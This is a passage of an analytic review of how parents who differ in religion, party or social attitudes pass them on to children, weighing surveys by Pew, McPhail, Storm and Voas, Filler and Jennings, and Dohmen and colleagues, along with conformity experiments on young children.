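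Contradiction between parents may also do harm in homes where one parent has no religion, even if the table doesn't show it. Suppose a girl hears her Baptist mother and her unbelieving father contradict each other for years, and gives up on religion because of it. In the table, she would appear to have followed her father, whereas a child who gave up on religion in a Protestant-Catholic home would appear to have followed neither parent.

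Something may also reduce how often religion is passed on in these homes. The religious parent was the mother in 83% of them, and mothers pass on their religion more often than fathers do. The religious side should therefore be above its midpoint, but Protestants are only 1.5 points above theirs and Catholics are 2.5 points below.

### Mothers, fathers and the missing Protestants

Children with one Protestant and one Catholic parent more often took their mother's religion than their father's. When the mother was Catholic, 38% of the children became Catholic and 29% Protestant. When the father was Catholic, 14% became Catholic and 49% Protestant. This is consistent with mothers doing more of the religious teaching. Among people whose parents belonged to two different religions, 46% said their mother was mainly responsible for their religious upbringing and 7% said their father was.

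Catholic mothers are six points above their midpoint and Protestant mothers one point above, while Catholic fathers are 18 points below theirs and Protestant fathers 19 below. The mothers' gains account for only a small part of the fathers' losses, so mothers having more influence can't be the whole explanation. The rest of the fathers' losses went mostly to "none".

The pattern was different in a 1974 national survey of Americans aged 13 to 18. *The Religious Identification of Children of Interfaith Marriages* (Nelsen, 1990) compared their religion with their parents' and found that children with one Catholic and one Protestant parent usually identified as Catholic, even when the mother was Protestant. They were more likely still to identify as Catholic when the mother was Catholic. When only one parent had a religion, the child was more likely to have none if the mother was the nonreligious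 parent.

People with one Catholic and one Protestant parent were more likely to identify as Catholic than Protestant in the 1974 survey, but less likely in the 2015 survey, by 29% to 38%. Age may explain part of the difference. A fifteen-year-old who lives at home will often name the church the family attends, while Pew's respondents were adults who had had time to leave it. In Pew Research Center's *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?* (2025), 85% of people who had switched religion said they did so by the age of 30, but only 46% as children or teenagers. Surveys of teenagers will therefore miss much of the switching.

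### Could older and more devout families explain it?

Pew did not adjust its percentages for other factors, so two differences between the rows could produce the shortfall in Protestant-Catholic homes even if contradiction had no effect.

The respondents' age is one factor. Two Protestants raised 48% of Americans born before 1946 but only 24% of Millennials, so people from such homes are older on average. Older Americans are more religious, which raises the Protestant midpoint. Age can't be the full explanation, though. The share of people with two Catholic parents changed much less across the generations (from 23% to 18%), as did the share with one Protestant and one Catholic parent (from 5% to 7%), so those two groups are closer in age. They still differ by seven points in the share who are "nones".

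The other difference is how religious the home was. Pew asked people from single-faith homes how important religion had been to their family, and their answers were strongly related to whether they kept the family's religion.

| Importance of religion to the family | "Nones" among those raised only by Catholics | "Nones" among those raised only by Protestants | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very important | 12% | 10% | 11% |
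| Somewhat important | 25% | 17% | 21% |
| Not too or not at all important | 33% | 26% | 29.5% |

Among people from Protestant-Catholic homes, 26% were "nones", which falls between the figures in the two lower rows. They were considerably less likely than people from same-faith homes to say that religion had been very important to their families. If most of these mixed homes were lukewarm about religion, they produced about as many "nones" as lukewarm homes where the parents agreed, and contradiction between the parents would not explain any further loss.

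That reading depends on people's memories of childhood. Those who have left a religion may decide in hindsight that it never mattered much to their family, which would make less religious homes seem to lose more children than they did. The reading also doesn't explain why those homes were less religious. Perhaps people who care little about religion are more willing to marry across religious lines, or perhaps couples who can't agree on a church stop going to one. Pew notes that it can't distinguish between these explanations using its data.

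Memory also affects how Pew sorted the families. A man with no religion might have had a Protestant mother and a Methodist father who never went to church. If he recalls his father as having no religion, Pew counts him as the child of a Protestant and a "none" instead of two Protestants. This makes parents who shared a religion look more successful at passing it on than they were.

How often parents appear to pass on their religion also depends on how broadly religion is defined. Among people raised by one Protestant and one religiously unaffiliated parent, 56% are Protestants, but only 24% belong to the same denominational family as their Protestant parent, such as Baptists or Methodists. In the first figure, a Baptist mother whose daughter becomes a Lutheran counts as having passed on her religion, though the mother may not think she has.

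Newer surveys give little help with mixed homes. Pew's 2023–24 survey of 36,908 Americans found that 70% of people raised as Protestants, 57% of those raised as Catholics and 73% of those raised without a religion still identified that way. But respondents could give only one answer for the religion they were raised in, even if they had a Catholic mother and a Protestant father. Among people raised without a religion, 46% of those aged 65 and over now have one, compared with 20% of those under 30. If that gap lasts as the younger group ages, the midpoint for homes with one religious and one nonreligious parent will shift toward no religion, and more of their children will leave the faith even if disagreement between parents has no more effect than before.

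An older American study, sometimes cited as evidence of stability, compared parents with their young adult children in 1970 and again in 2005. Its director, the sociologist Vern Bengtson, told Christianity Today (2013) that over half of the young adults belonged to their parents' religious tradition in both periods. That figure combines families whose parents agreed with families whose parents differed, so we can't tell from it whether mixed homes became better or worse at passing on religion.

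### How religious the child is

The largest study of the second outcome is *Religious Heterogamy and the Intergenerational Transmission of Religion* by the sociologist Brian McPhail (2019). "Heterogamy" here means marriage between people of different religions, or between someone with a religion and someone without. McPhail's final sample of 41,941 people in 37 countries came from a 2008 survey by the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), a group of national agencies that ask the same questions in many countries.

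McPhail combined four answers into one score: how religious people said they were, how firmly they believed in God, how often they attended services and how often they prayed. He compared people within each country, adjusting for age, sex, education, marital status, children and whether they lived in a city. Comparing within countries matters because secular countries might have both more mixed marriages and fewer believers.

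People whose parents had two different religions scored 0.104 standard deviations lower than people whose parents shared one. This small gap would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th, and is little more than a third of the gap McPhail found between women and men. For people with one unaffiliated parent, the gap was 0.404 standard deviations, which would move the same person to about the 34th percentile.

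He concludes that parents who share a religion pass it on more effectively. His numbers support that when mixed homes are compared with homes where both parents share a religion, but homes with one unaffiliated parent also fall almost exactly midway between same-religion homes and homes with two unaffiliated parents. Compared with people whose parents shared a religion, people with one unaffiliated parent scored 0.404 lower and people with two scored 0.817 lower, half of which is 0.409.

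The same test also applies to attendance. McPhail divided parents into those who went to services at least monthly, those who went less than monthly but at least once a year, and those who went less than once a year ("never" in the table). Scores are in standard deviations. The first row repeats the result for religion, and its reference group, scored 0, is people whose parents shared a religion. In the other rows, the reference group is people whose parents both went at least monthly.

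| Parents | Midpoint | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| One with a religion, one without | −0.409 | −0.404 |
| One monthly, one less often | −0.266 | −0.250 |
| One monthly, one never | −0.532 | −0.460 |
| One less than monthly, one never | −0.797 | −0.756 |

None of the mixed homes falls below its midpoint. When one parent went to church at least monthly and the other never went, the children were 0.07 more religious than the midpoint, a difference too large to be chance in a sample of this size. A possible reason is that a churchgoing parent can take a child along, while staying at home teaches little in particular.

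Those children were also slightly more religious than the children of two parents who both attended less than monthly (−0.460 against −0.531). If religiousness depended on consistency between parents, the children of two occasional churchgoers should have been more religious, because their parents set the same example. Averaging can explain the result, since a mother who goes to church every week and a father who never goes may have a higher average attendance than two parents who go at Christmas and Easter.

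A single scale from less to more religious has the same limitation described earlier for questions with two outcomes. If the religious parent has more influence, that could hide any harm from the parents contradicting each other. McPhail also had to drop the roughly 11% of respondents who couldn't or wouldn't say how often both of their parents attended services, and children whose parents sent mixed signals may be overrepresented in that group.

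This problem affects comparisons less when parents have two different religions, because both parents are on the religious side of the scale. Averaging predicts little or no gap there, but McPhail found one of 0.104. The result resembles Pew's extra "nones" in Protestant-Catholic homes and seems to have the same cause. When McPhail compared people whose parents had attended services equally often, the gap disappeared (the estimate became +0.028, indistinguishable from zero). The gap for people with one unaffiliated parent shrank from 0.404 to 0.125, so attendance accounts for about two-thirds of it.

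McPhail takes this to mean that children of mixed-faith parents are less religious because their parents practised less and so set a weaker example. That seems right, but disagreement may still be a cause, because it can lead parents to practise less. A Catholic and a Lutheran who would each have gone to church every week with a spouse of their own faith may settle on going twice a year, and their child would then absorb less religion.

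### Does consistency between parents matter?

Storm and Voas (2012), in *The Intergenerational Transmission of Religious Service Attendance*, say more bluntly that agreement between parents has no effect beyond their average attendance. They used the same ISSP surveys and plotted how often people attended services against the average attendance of their mother and father. The points fell close to a straight line with a slope of about 0.5, where 0 would mean parents had no influence and 1 would mean a one-to-one match. They read this as a sign that parents and the surrounding national culture matter about equally.

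The line relating parents' attendance to their children's doesn't bend upward where both parents attend every week. Social learning theory, in which children copy the behaviour they see around them, predicts that it should, because a strong and consistent example should have extra influence. Storm and Voas also ran regressions for Britain and the United States that took account of whether the parents shared a religion, and concluded that consistency between a mother's and a father's religion doesn't appear to help transmission. Mothers' and fathers' attendance had the same effect, even though mothers have a large advantage in passing on religious affiliation. Children may get their affiliation from the parent who taught them about religion, and learn to attend from whichever parent went to services.

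The straight line is weaker evidence about mixed homes than it looks, because the graph plots each couple's average attendance. A couple who both attend a few times a year can have the same average as a couple in which one goes weekly and the other never goes. If the second kind were worse at passing on religion, the graph wouldn't show it. McPhail's categories separate the two kinds, and the second did slightly better. But he used the same 2008 survey, so the two studies support each other less than studies of two independent samples would.

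These results also conflict with much earlier research, including some that Storm and Voas cite. Several studies found that two churchgoing parents are more likely than one to raise a churchgoer, and that children whose parents share a religion are more likely to keep attending as adults. Much of this conflict may come from using different benchmarks. Two churchgoing parents would always be more likely than one to raise a churchgoer if parents' influences average, so that finding doesn't show that consistency adds anything.

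Voas and Crockett (2005), in *Religion in Britain*, used two long-running British surveys and found that parents pass on only about half of their religiosity but almost always pass on a lack of religion. In *Sociologists and faith*, a blog summary of the article, the pastor bromleyboy (2005) reports that a child with two churchgoing parents had about a 48% chance of becoming a churchgoing adult, and half that chance if only one parent went at least once a month.

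The British result is what averaging predicts, or slightly below it. About 24% of children with one churchgoing parent become churchgoers, half the rate for children with two. If we assume that between 0% and 5% of children of two non-churchgoers take up churchgoing, the midpoint between their rate and the rate for children of two churchgoers is between 24% and 26.5%. The figures are second-hand and approximate, so a difference of a point or two means nothing here.

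The low British numbers are due more to the national decline in religion than to disagreement between parents. Peped's *An Analysis of No Religion* reports from the British Social Attitudes survey that 45% of people brought up Christian end up without a religion, as do 95% of those brought up without one. If those rates held for couples who agreed, averaging them would leave 70% of children with one Christian parent and one "none" without a religion. In American homes of this kind, the figure is 34% when the Christian parent is Protestant and 42% when that parent is Catholic. British mothers in mixed marriages could therefore pass on their faith far less often than American ones even if the disagreement did no extra harm. The British trend has continued, and Humanists UK's *Non-religion is the new normal* (2026), a campaign group's analysis of the same survey, finds that six in ten people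 under 35 have no religion.

The later ISSP round from 2018 allows a rough check on whether parents' churchgoing still explains the gap. Leite and Dias (2023), in *Religious Discrimination Toward Other Religious Groups*, compared 4,717 people whose parents had different religions with 27,294 whose parents had the same one, across 26 countries. The first group attended services less often, by 0.55 points on a scale of about nine steps. Their mothers had also attended less, by 0.66 points, and their fathers by 1.70, so the average for the two parents was 1.18 points lower. With Storm and Voas's slope of about a half, the difference in parents' attendance alone would predict a gap of 0.59 among the children, slightly more than the actual 0.55.

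The match may be partly coincidence, because the studies scaled attendance slightly differently. Leite and Dias also compared raw averages, whereas McPhail adjusted for country and age. Still, their figures show that in a typical mixed home, the mother attends somewhat less often than other mothers and the father hardly attends at all.

### Less religious, or differently religious?

These scores all measure religiousness by belief in God, prayer and attendance at services, which suits Christianity, Judaism and Islam better than other religions. These measures may also work poorly for mixed families. McPhail raises this objection to his own study, drawing on researchers who have spent time with interreligious families in Britain and the United States. They argue that children who seem less religious on standard questions might be better described as differently religious. For example, a woman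 with a Hindu mother and a Catholic father might celebrate Diwali and Christmas and keep a small shrine in her kitchen, but go to no regular service. She would score low on attendance and might not know how to answer a question about God, although religion is part of her daily life.

If the objection is right, the gap between mixed and same-faith homes should be widest on measures tied to membership of a particular congregation, and should shrink or reverse on beliefs and practices less tied to membership. Leite and Dias report results for both kinds of measure. Compared with people from same-faith homes, people whose parents had different religions scored 0.24 standard deviations lower on attending services and 0.25 lower on visiting holy places. They scored 0.18 lower on how often they prayed, 0.13 lower on belief in life after death and 0.12 lower on belief in the supernatural powers of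 dead ancestors.

The order is roughly what the objection predicts, although belief in heaven (0.21 lower) is a partial exception, and all the gaps are in the same direction. Children of mixed homes keep loose beliefs more often than churchgoing, but they are still somewhat less likely than other people to hold those beliefs. On this evidence, they are less religious as well as differently religious. However, belief in ancestral spirits is a poor test in a mostly European sample, and no question covers combining two traditions.

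American figures also suggest this, but they are inconclusive. Among the children of a Protestant and a Catholic in Pew's survey, 7% had some other religion, about double the midpoint of 3.5%, but that is only about 24 people. Many of the extra "nones" may also be less secular than the label implies. In 2025, 54% of Americans without a religion told Pew that an extremely or very important reason they had none was that they didn't need religion to be spiritual. The survey didn't report whether those who grew up in mixed homes gave this reason more often.

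The objection changes what a low score means, but it doesn't show fidelity in the sense used here. The woman with the shrine and the Christmas tree hasn't adopted either parent's religion as that parent holds it, just as a Dutch teenager who settled on a centre party between his parents' parties hadn't adopted either of theirs. But a survey that recorded her as a "none" would miss both parents' influence. A better survey would ask about each parent's practices and whether the child still keeps any of them.

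## Social attitudes and personal values

Most children can name the party their parents vote for or the church they attend. Views on how far to trust strangers, or whether mothers of small children should go out to work, have no such labels, so children must infer them from what their parents say and do. Parents who differ on these questions may never notice.

Parents pass these views on less reliably than party. *Familial Origins of Gender Role Attitudes* (Filler and Jennings, 2015) used the 1997 round of a study that began with high-school seniors in 1965. The former seniors, their spouses and their children (average age 23) answered separately, giving 533 sets of mother, father and child. For party, the correlation between parent and child was between .45 and .50, depending on the sex of each. For five questions about women's place in public life and at home, it averaged .35 between mothers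 and daughters and .27 between fathers and sons. For 13 other attitudes, on subjects from marijuana to big business, the averages for the same pairs were .21 and .25.

Disagreement between parents is also much more common on such questions. In 2015, about four in five American couples shared a party or were both independents. In the 1997 families, only 45% of couples gave matching answers on whether women should have an equal role in business and government, even after Filler and Jennings had reduced the seven possible answers to three. The figure was 25% on whether the country had gone too far in pushing equal rights.

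### Landing between the parents

Surveys usually measure attitudes on a scale, so a child's answer can easily fall halfway between the parents' answers, whereas party and religion are categories, and a child of a Catholic and a Protestant can't easily be halfway between the two.

Suppose a mother rates her trust in strangers at 2 on a ten-point scale, the father rates his at 8, and all their children end up at 5. None of the children matches either parent, so the neither rate is 100%, even though each child may have understood both parents perfectly and given them equal weight.

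Measuring distance instead of counting matches doesn't solve the problem behind the 50% ceiling, because when parents disagree, a child's average distance from them still can't be 0. If the parents are at 2 and 8, a child at 5 is 3 points from each. A child who copies the mother exactly is 0 points from her and 6 from the father, which also averages 3. Any child between the two parents has the same average, and no child can have a lower one. If both parents are at 2, a child can be 0 points from both.

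The children at 5 could also have ignored their parents, if 5 is the population average. To tell blending from lost influence, researchers need couples whose midpoint differs from that average. Suppose parents pass on half of their own distance from the average, so that two parents at 8 have children who average 6.5. If children blend their parents' views, a parent at 6 and a parent at 10 should also have children who average 6.5. If the contradiction weakened the parents' influence, their children would average closer to 5.

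### Gender roles

Filler and Jennings compared each parent with the child separately, and also tested whether agreement between the parents mattered. They split the couples on each question into those who gave the same answer and those who didn't. For the two questions that asked parents to rate the women's movement and Hillary Clinton from 0 to 100, they counted ratings within 10 points of each other as agreement. They found, as the 2009 article on the same study did, that a parent usually resembled the child less when the spouse disagreed.

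Filler and Jennings report that parent-child correlations were higher when the parents agreed in 19 of 20 comparisons, with a tie in the other. But their table also shows a reversal. On whether equal rights had gone too far, fathers and sons were more alike when the parents differed (.26) than when they agreed (.18). Most of the statistically significant differences involved daughters. Filler and Jennings still see the overall pattern as strong evidence that consistency at home matters.

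As with match rates, though, the correlation with one parent should fall in mixed homes even if contradiction does no harm. Suppose the child's view is

*b* × (*w* × mother's view + (1 − *w*) × father's view) + everything else,

where *b* is the parents' total influence and *w* is the mother's share of it. When the parents hold the same view, the child's correlation with either of them reflects the whole of *b*. When the parents' views are unrelated, the correlation with the mother reflects only her share and the correlation with the father only his. If *b* is the same in both kinds of home, and views are about equally spread out in both, the two correlations in mixed homes should add up to roughly the single correlation in agreeing homes. A smaller sum would suggest that contradiction had reduced the parents' total influence.

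The table applies this test to the published correlations. In the columns for parents who differ, the first number is the correlation with the mother and the second with the father.

| Question | Daughters, parents agree | Daughters, parents differ | Sons, parents agree | Sons, parents differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal role for women | .47 | .27 + .00 = .27 | .21 | .10 + .21 = .31 |
| Women's movement | .52 | .38 + .07 = .45 | .29 | .19 + .23 = .42 |
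| Hillary Clinton | .57 | .45 + .29 = .74 | .39 | .27 + .34 = .61 |
| Equal rights gone too far | .29 | .24 + .08 = .32 | .18 | .11 + .26 = .37 |
| Mothers should stay home | .30 | .29 + .26 = .55 | .45 | .13 + .11 = .24 |
| Average | .43 | .47 | .30 | .39 |

On average, the sum is slightly larger than the correlation in agreeing homes, for both daughters and sons. It is smaller than that correlation for daughters on women's equal role and for sons on mothers staying home, but the groups are small enough that a gap of .2 could be chance.

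The test depends on how similar the differing spouses' answers still were. For example, two spouses can rate Hillary Clinton differently and both dislike her. If differing spouses' answers correlate at *r*, the expected sum rises to about (1 + *r*) times the correlation in agreeing homes. For daughters and sons combined, the sums average .43 and the correlations in agreeing homes average .37, so the sums would fall below the expected value only if *r* were above about .17. An *r* that high is possible for the Clinton ratings, since spouses tend to share a party. It is less likely for a question with three answers, because removing the couples who gave the same answer also removes most of the similarity between spouses.

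The study's most striking result is how much less daughters resemble their fathers when the parents disagree. The father-daughter correlation averages .43 when the mother agrees with the father and .14 when she doesn't, while the mother-daughter correlation still averages .33 when the parents disagree. This looks like unequal influence, with daughters mostly following their mothers. Sons of parents who disagree lean toward their fathers, though less strongly (.23 against .16). The Dutch pupils' party preferences also leaned toward the parent of the same sex. Filler and Jennings suggest that mothers and daughters are emotionally closer and talk more, and that women's roles matter more to them than to the men in the family.

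### Risk and trust

The best-known evidence on attitudes further removed from politics comes from Germany. In *The Intergenerational Transmission of Risk and Trust Attitudes*, Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2008) studied 3,751 people aged 17 and over whose parents had both taken part in the same national household survey. Interviewers were told to question each family member separately. Respondents rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and answered three questions about trusting other people. Answers to these questions had predicted behaviour in earlier experiments, where people who said they took risks gambled more in a lottery with real money and people who said they trusted others sent more money to a stranger.

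When either parent's willingness to take risks was one standard deviation higher, the child's was about 0.16 standard deviations higher. For trust, mothers had more influence than fathers. Children's answers about risk in driving, money, sport, health and career each resembled their parents' answers on the same subject, even after Dohmen and colleagues controlled for the other subjects. So parents and children can be alike in some detail on matters for which neither has a label.

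Couples tended to be alike too, and Dohmen and colleagues argue that this reinforces transmission. It does in the sense that the two parents' effects add up. If both are one standard deviation bolder than average, the child gets 0.16 from each, or 0.32 in all. Similarity also makes one parent look more influential when the other is left out of the calculation. When Dohmen and colleagues did this, the remaining parent's apparent effect grew by about half, because it now included some of the missing parent's influence. Neither result requires agreement to have an effect of its own, which would mean that each parent's 0.16 was larger when the other parent was like-minded.

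The 2012 version of the study tested this by comparing parents less than one standard deviation apart with parents further apart, and concluded that attitudes to risk passed on better when parents were alike. Spörlein, Kristen and Schmidt (2024) reran the analysis on the same data in a replication named after the original, *The intergenerational transmission of risk and trust attitudes*. The mother's effect on her child's willingness to take risks was 0.14 when the parents were alike and 0.11 when they weren't, but the margins of error overlapped widely, so the original data don't support the 2012 conclusion.

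The standard error of the mother's effect was 0.022 in the full sample. It must be larger in each half, probably 0.03 or more, so the data are compatible with both no loss and a loss of more than half.

Spörlein and colleagues then repeated the test with a German survey of twins aged about 17 and 23 and again found no reliable difference between like-minded and differing parents. Across the old and new data they made 54 comparisons of family conditions, including conflict at home and number of siblings. Three differences were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and none concerned agreement between parents. The twin survey was a poor test for risk because the twins resembled their parents so little that agreement had little to strengthen. The effects were about 0.06 for mothers and 0.04 for fathers. For trust they were 0.19 and 0.13, close to the original estimates.

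Comparing twins was meant to separate the effects of upbringing and genes. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people. Willingness to take risks correlated at .34 between identical twins and .15 between fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives a rough estimate that genes account for 38% of the variation. In a fuller model, genes accounted for 33%, experiences the twins didn't share for 67%, and their shared home for none. For trust, the shares in the larger of two samples were 43% for genes, 52% for separate experiences and 5% for the shared home. Adding the parents' attitudes to the model mainly reduced the genetic share, which suggests that parents and children resemble each other on these attitudes largely because they share genes.

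If that is right, we would expect averaging. A child gets half of her genes from each parent, so if genetic effects simply add up, the child of a cautious mother and a daring father will on average be somewhere in between, whether or not the parents' behaviour is consistent.

But the twin method can miss some of the influence of parents who differ from each other. If one twin takes after the cautious mother and the other after the daring father, the model attributes the difference to experiences the twins didn't share, even though both learned their attitude at home. It also assumes that parents treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal ones. An estimate of zero for the effect of the shared home therefore doesn't mean that parents have no influence.

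### Knowing what a parent values

A child needs some idea of her mother's views about tradition to adopt them, whereas she can inherit caution without knowing that her mother is cautious. Cashmore and Goodnow (1985), in *Agreement between generations*, made this point thirty years before Ojeda and Hatemi applied the perceive-then-adopt model to party identification. They proposed that agreement between parents mainly helps the child perceive their position accurately, while a warm relationship makes the child more willing to accept it.

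They applied the idea by asking mothers, fathers and firstborn adolescents in Australia about jobs and about which qualities children should develop. In some families everyone was born in Australia, and in others the parents were born in Italy. Comparing the two groups helped to separate what families pass on from what parents and children share because they grew up in the same culture.

*Parenting and Adolescents' Accuracy in Perceiving Parental Values* (Knafo and Schwartz, 2003) describes the larger test, which studied 547 adolescents aged 16 to 18 and their parents in Israel. The parents reported which values they wanted their child to hold, and the adolescents reported which values they thought their parents wanted them to hold. Accuracy was measured by how closely the two reports matched. Adolescents were more accurate when their parents actually agreed with each other and when they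 perceived their parents as agreeing. They were less accurate when they perceived conflict over values. These relationships held for mothers and fathers with both sons and daughters.

Children of warm and responsive parents were also more accurate about what their parents wanted, so warmth isn't linked only to acceptance, though Cashmore and Goodnow's division might suggest that it is. Part of the link between parents' agreement and children's accuracy may be arithmetic. Suppose a boy thinks of "what my parents want" as one thing and puts it at 5. If both parents are at 5, he is right about both. If they are at 2 and 8, he is wrong by 3 points about each, though he has judged their average correctly.

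Researchers study acceptance by comparing adolescents' own values with the values they attribute to their parents. Knafo and Schwartz's *Relational identification with parents, parenting, and parent-child value similarity among adolescents* found that adolescents who identified more with their parents were more accepting of what they thought their parents wanted. Their *Identity formation and parent-child value congruence in adolescence* (2004) sorted 267 adolescents by whether they had explored different identities and whether they had committed to one. Those who had explored were more accurate about their parents' values, and those who had committed were more accepting of them. An adolescent can therefore know what her parents want and still be undecided about it, or accept what she thinks their values are without having examined them closely.

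Agreement between parents could matter a good deal even if it only helped children perceive their parents' values more accurately. Suppose, with invented figures, that the correlation between a parent's values and the child's perception of them is .6 when parents agree and .4 when they differ, and that the child's own values correlate at .5 with that perception in both kinds of home. If the parent influences the child only through this perception, the correlation between parent and child is the product of the two, which gives .30 when parents agree and .20 when they differ. The correlation would be a third lower in mixed homes, even though children there were just as willing to accept their parents' values.

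The Israeli results don't establish that agreement between parents makes children more accurate about their parents' values. Parents who often talk about their values may come to agree with each other and also make those values clearer to their children.

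## How disagreement could weaken transmission

Suppose the daughter of a Democratic mother and a Republican father grows up to support neither party. She may have misread what her parents supported. She may have understood both positions and made her own choice. Her parents may have stopped talking about politics to keep the peace, so she heard little about their views. Or friends, teachers and neighbours may have had more influence on her because her parents disagreed.

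These processes can overlap. A couple who avoid politics will also leave their daughter unsure what they think, which may make her easier for friends to persuade. But each process implies something different about what the child knows, how the parents behave and which views the child ends up with, so evidence can sometimes tell them apart.

### Misreading the parents

If disagreement makes it harder for children to tell what their parents believe, children whose parents disagree should make more mistakes about their parents' positions. They should still adopt the positions they think their parents hold about as often as other children do. Talk at home should reduce the mistakes.

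Ojeda and Hatemi's 1988 survey supports the first prediction. The correlation between a parent's party and the child's belief about it was .76 for mothers and .77 for fathers when the parents agreed, but .47 and .38 when they differed. The 50% ceiling doesn't apply here, because a child can be right about both a Democratic mother and a Republican father. The survey supports the second prediction less well, because the correlation between the child's belief and the child's own party was also lower in mixed homes, by .17 for mothers and .19 for fathers. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since a child who believes one parent is a Democrat and the other a Republican can't follow both.

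Multiplying the two correlations, as in the earlier example about values, gives a rough estimate of how much the misreading matters. For mothers, the product is .76 × .58 = .44 in agreeing homes and .47 × .41 = .19 in mixed ones. If children in mixed homes had read their mothers as accurately as other children did, the second figure would have been .76 × .41 = .31, and the gap would have been about half as large. The result for fathers is also about half.

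The misreading could also have causes other than contradictory messages. Many children probably assume that their parents support the same party. A boy who hears his father complain about Democrats every evening, and has never heard his mother mention politics, may decide that both are Republicans. He would be right if his parents agreed, but wrong about his mother if they didn't. People who marry across party lines may also be less attached to their own party, which would make their party harder for their children to identify even if they had married someone who shared it.

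Ojeda and Hatemi's second survey, of mothers and their mostly grown children in 2006 and 2008, included a question about how often the adults at home had talked about politics. About 22% of the children said never and 48% said once in a while. Children who remembered more talk identified their mother's party more accurately, but talk had no reliable effect on whether they then adopted it. We would expect this if disagreement blurs the signal children receive, but the survey had no answers from fathers, so it can't show whether talk helps when parents differ. More talk in a mixed home might make each parent's position clearer or just add contradictions.

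Iyengar and colleagues report that children's errors about partisan parents fell from 26% in 1965 to 4% in 2015, but this is weak evidence that a blurred signal weakens transmission, partly because the two samples differ. The 1965 children were high-school seniors in a national study. The 2015 children were 18 to 27 years old, and their parents, who belonged to an online survey panel, had recruited them for a five-dollar reward. A son who agrees to fill in a political survey for his mother probably knows her party better than most sons do. Iyengar and colleagues compared panel members who recruited a relative with those who failed to and found a difference only in sex, but this comparison doesn't cover the children. Over those fifty years, the parties also moved further apart and partisans came to dislike each other more, so better perception is only one of several changes that could have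 strengthened transmission.

The larger difficulty is that the share of children in mixed homes who have neither parent's party doesn't seem to have fallen. It was about a quarter in 1965 and is about a quarter in recent voter files. If misreading were the main cause, the share should have dropped as mistakes became rare. It might have stayed level if another cause grew at the same time, and no one has published error rates for mixed homes separately. Still, the trend counts slightly against the blurred signal as an explanation for mixed homes today.

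### Choosing between two clear positions

If children see both parents' positions clearly and choose one of them, few should end up holding neither. Their choices should also follow a pattern. For example, they might side with the parent they feel closer to or choose the less demanding position.

Some evidence suggests that closeness matters. In Ojeda and Hatemi's 1988 survey, people who felt more supported by their parents were more likely to adopt the party they believed a parent had, but they were no more likely to be right about that parent's party. The measure of support combined three questions about whether the parents listened to their worries, understood their feelings and would lend them a few hundred dollars. Each question asked about both parents together, so the answers can't show whether the child of a mixed couple follows the more supportive parent.

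When parents differ in religion, some children surely adopt the less demanding position, but there is no sign of a general tendency to do so. If most did, children would on average be less religious than the midpoint between their parents. In McPhail's 37-country data, children with one parent who attended services at least monthly and one who never did were slightly more religious than the midpoint. American children of a Catholic and a "none" become Catholic nearly as often as averaging predicts.

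Experiments can show more than surveys because the researcher controls what each adult tells the child. In *Going With the Flow*, Corriveau, Fusaro and Harris (2009) tested 3- and 4-year-olds with unfamiliar names for objects. In one experiment, three of four adults pointed to the same object for a new name. In the other, two of three did. The remaining adult pointed to a different object, and the children sided with the majority. Then only the dissenter and one member of the majority stayed, and they kept contradicting each other about new names.

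This second stage resembles a home with two parents who disagree. According to *Going With the Flow*, the children still mistrusted the former dissenter, apparently because they had learned whom to believe from people who had since left the room. Grandparents, neighbours and a congregation could have the same effect in a mixed home. A girl in a Catholic town with a Catholic mother and a Baptist father may come to see her father as the odd one out, even though only one person at home disagrees with him.

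Morgan, Laland and Harris, in *The Development of Adaptive Conformity in Young Children*, varied the amount of disagreement more finely. They tested 122 children at a Boston science museum, aged from just under 3 to almost 9. Each child saw two sets of dots for 3.5 seconds and said whether Big Bird or Grover had more. The child then watched a video of ten women giving their answers, with anywhere from none to all ten choosing Grover. After the video, the child could change the first answer. Each child played five rounds.

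A unanimous panel had a strong effect at every age. Morgan and colleagues estimate that a child with no other information would follow it 90% of the time. Responses to a split panel differed by age. Children of 3 and 4 ignored any split panel, reacting in much the same way whether nine of the ten women agreed with them or nine disagreed. Six-year-olds responded in proportion to the size of the majority. Seven-year-olds gave majorities more weight than their size warranted, so seven against three influenced them almost as much as nine against one.

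The model behind these results has a simple core. If *q* is the share of adults who give an answer and *s* is the child's sensitivity to majorities, the pull towards that answer is

*q*^*s* / (*q*^*s* + (1 − *q*)^*s*) − 0.5.

A unanimous panel has the maximum pull, 0.5, for any positive *s*. When seven of ten adults agree, the pull is 0.2 if *s* is 1, the proportional response of a six-year-old. The pull is about 0.43 if *s* is 3 and about 0.04 if *s* is 0.2, which is closer to how the youngest children behaved.

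The formula gives two parents who agree the full pull of 0.5. It gives a lone parent the same pull, because a lone parent has no one to disagree with. This fits the finding that lone parents pass on their religion almost as often as couples who share one. If two parents differ, their influences cancel out at any value of *s*. The formula assumes this cancellation, so the result is not evidence that children treat an even split as no information.

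The game also had only two answers, so a child who ignored a split panel would give the same results as a child who sided with one half of it at random. In a family these are very different outcomes, because a child who ignores both parents may adopt a position that neither holds.

Another experiment, which Morgan and colleagues cite, suggests that a second source does help children learn. Children aged 3 to 6 copied an action more faithfully after two people had each shown it once than after one person had shown it twice. Two agreeing parents would then have an advantage over a lone parent, at least in teaching simple actions.

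All these children were answering strangers about dots, names or toys, and some may have followed the majority only to fit in. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* summarises several studies that support this possibility. In one, 4-year-olds conformed more when they answered aloud in public than when they pointed in private. In another, children went along with adults who had chosen the wrong line as the longest, but relied on their own judgment when they needed the longest line to build a bridge for a toy rabbit. Something similar probably happens in families, where a boy who says grace because both his parents do may stop after he leaves home.

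### Silence between parents

Parents who disagree may prefer to avoid the subject. If so, politically mixed couples would probably talk about politics and take part in it less than other couples, and religiously mixed couples would practise their religion less.

For politics, this idea draws on cross-pressure theory, which comes from Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet's study of the 1940 American election. They argued that people whose loyalties pull them in opposite directions avoid the conflict by withdrawing, so they lose interest, decide late or don't vote. A Democrat with a Republican husband is under this kind of pressure at home. If she responds by dropping politics, her children will hear less about her party than they would if their father were also a Democrat.

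The voter records that Hersh and Ghitza used to count mixed couples also show who voted. The table compares partisans whose spouse belonged to another party, or to none, with partisans whose spouse shared their party, after adjusting for age, race, sex and state. Each figure is the percentage-point difference in the chance of voting for someone who would otherwise have a 50% chance.

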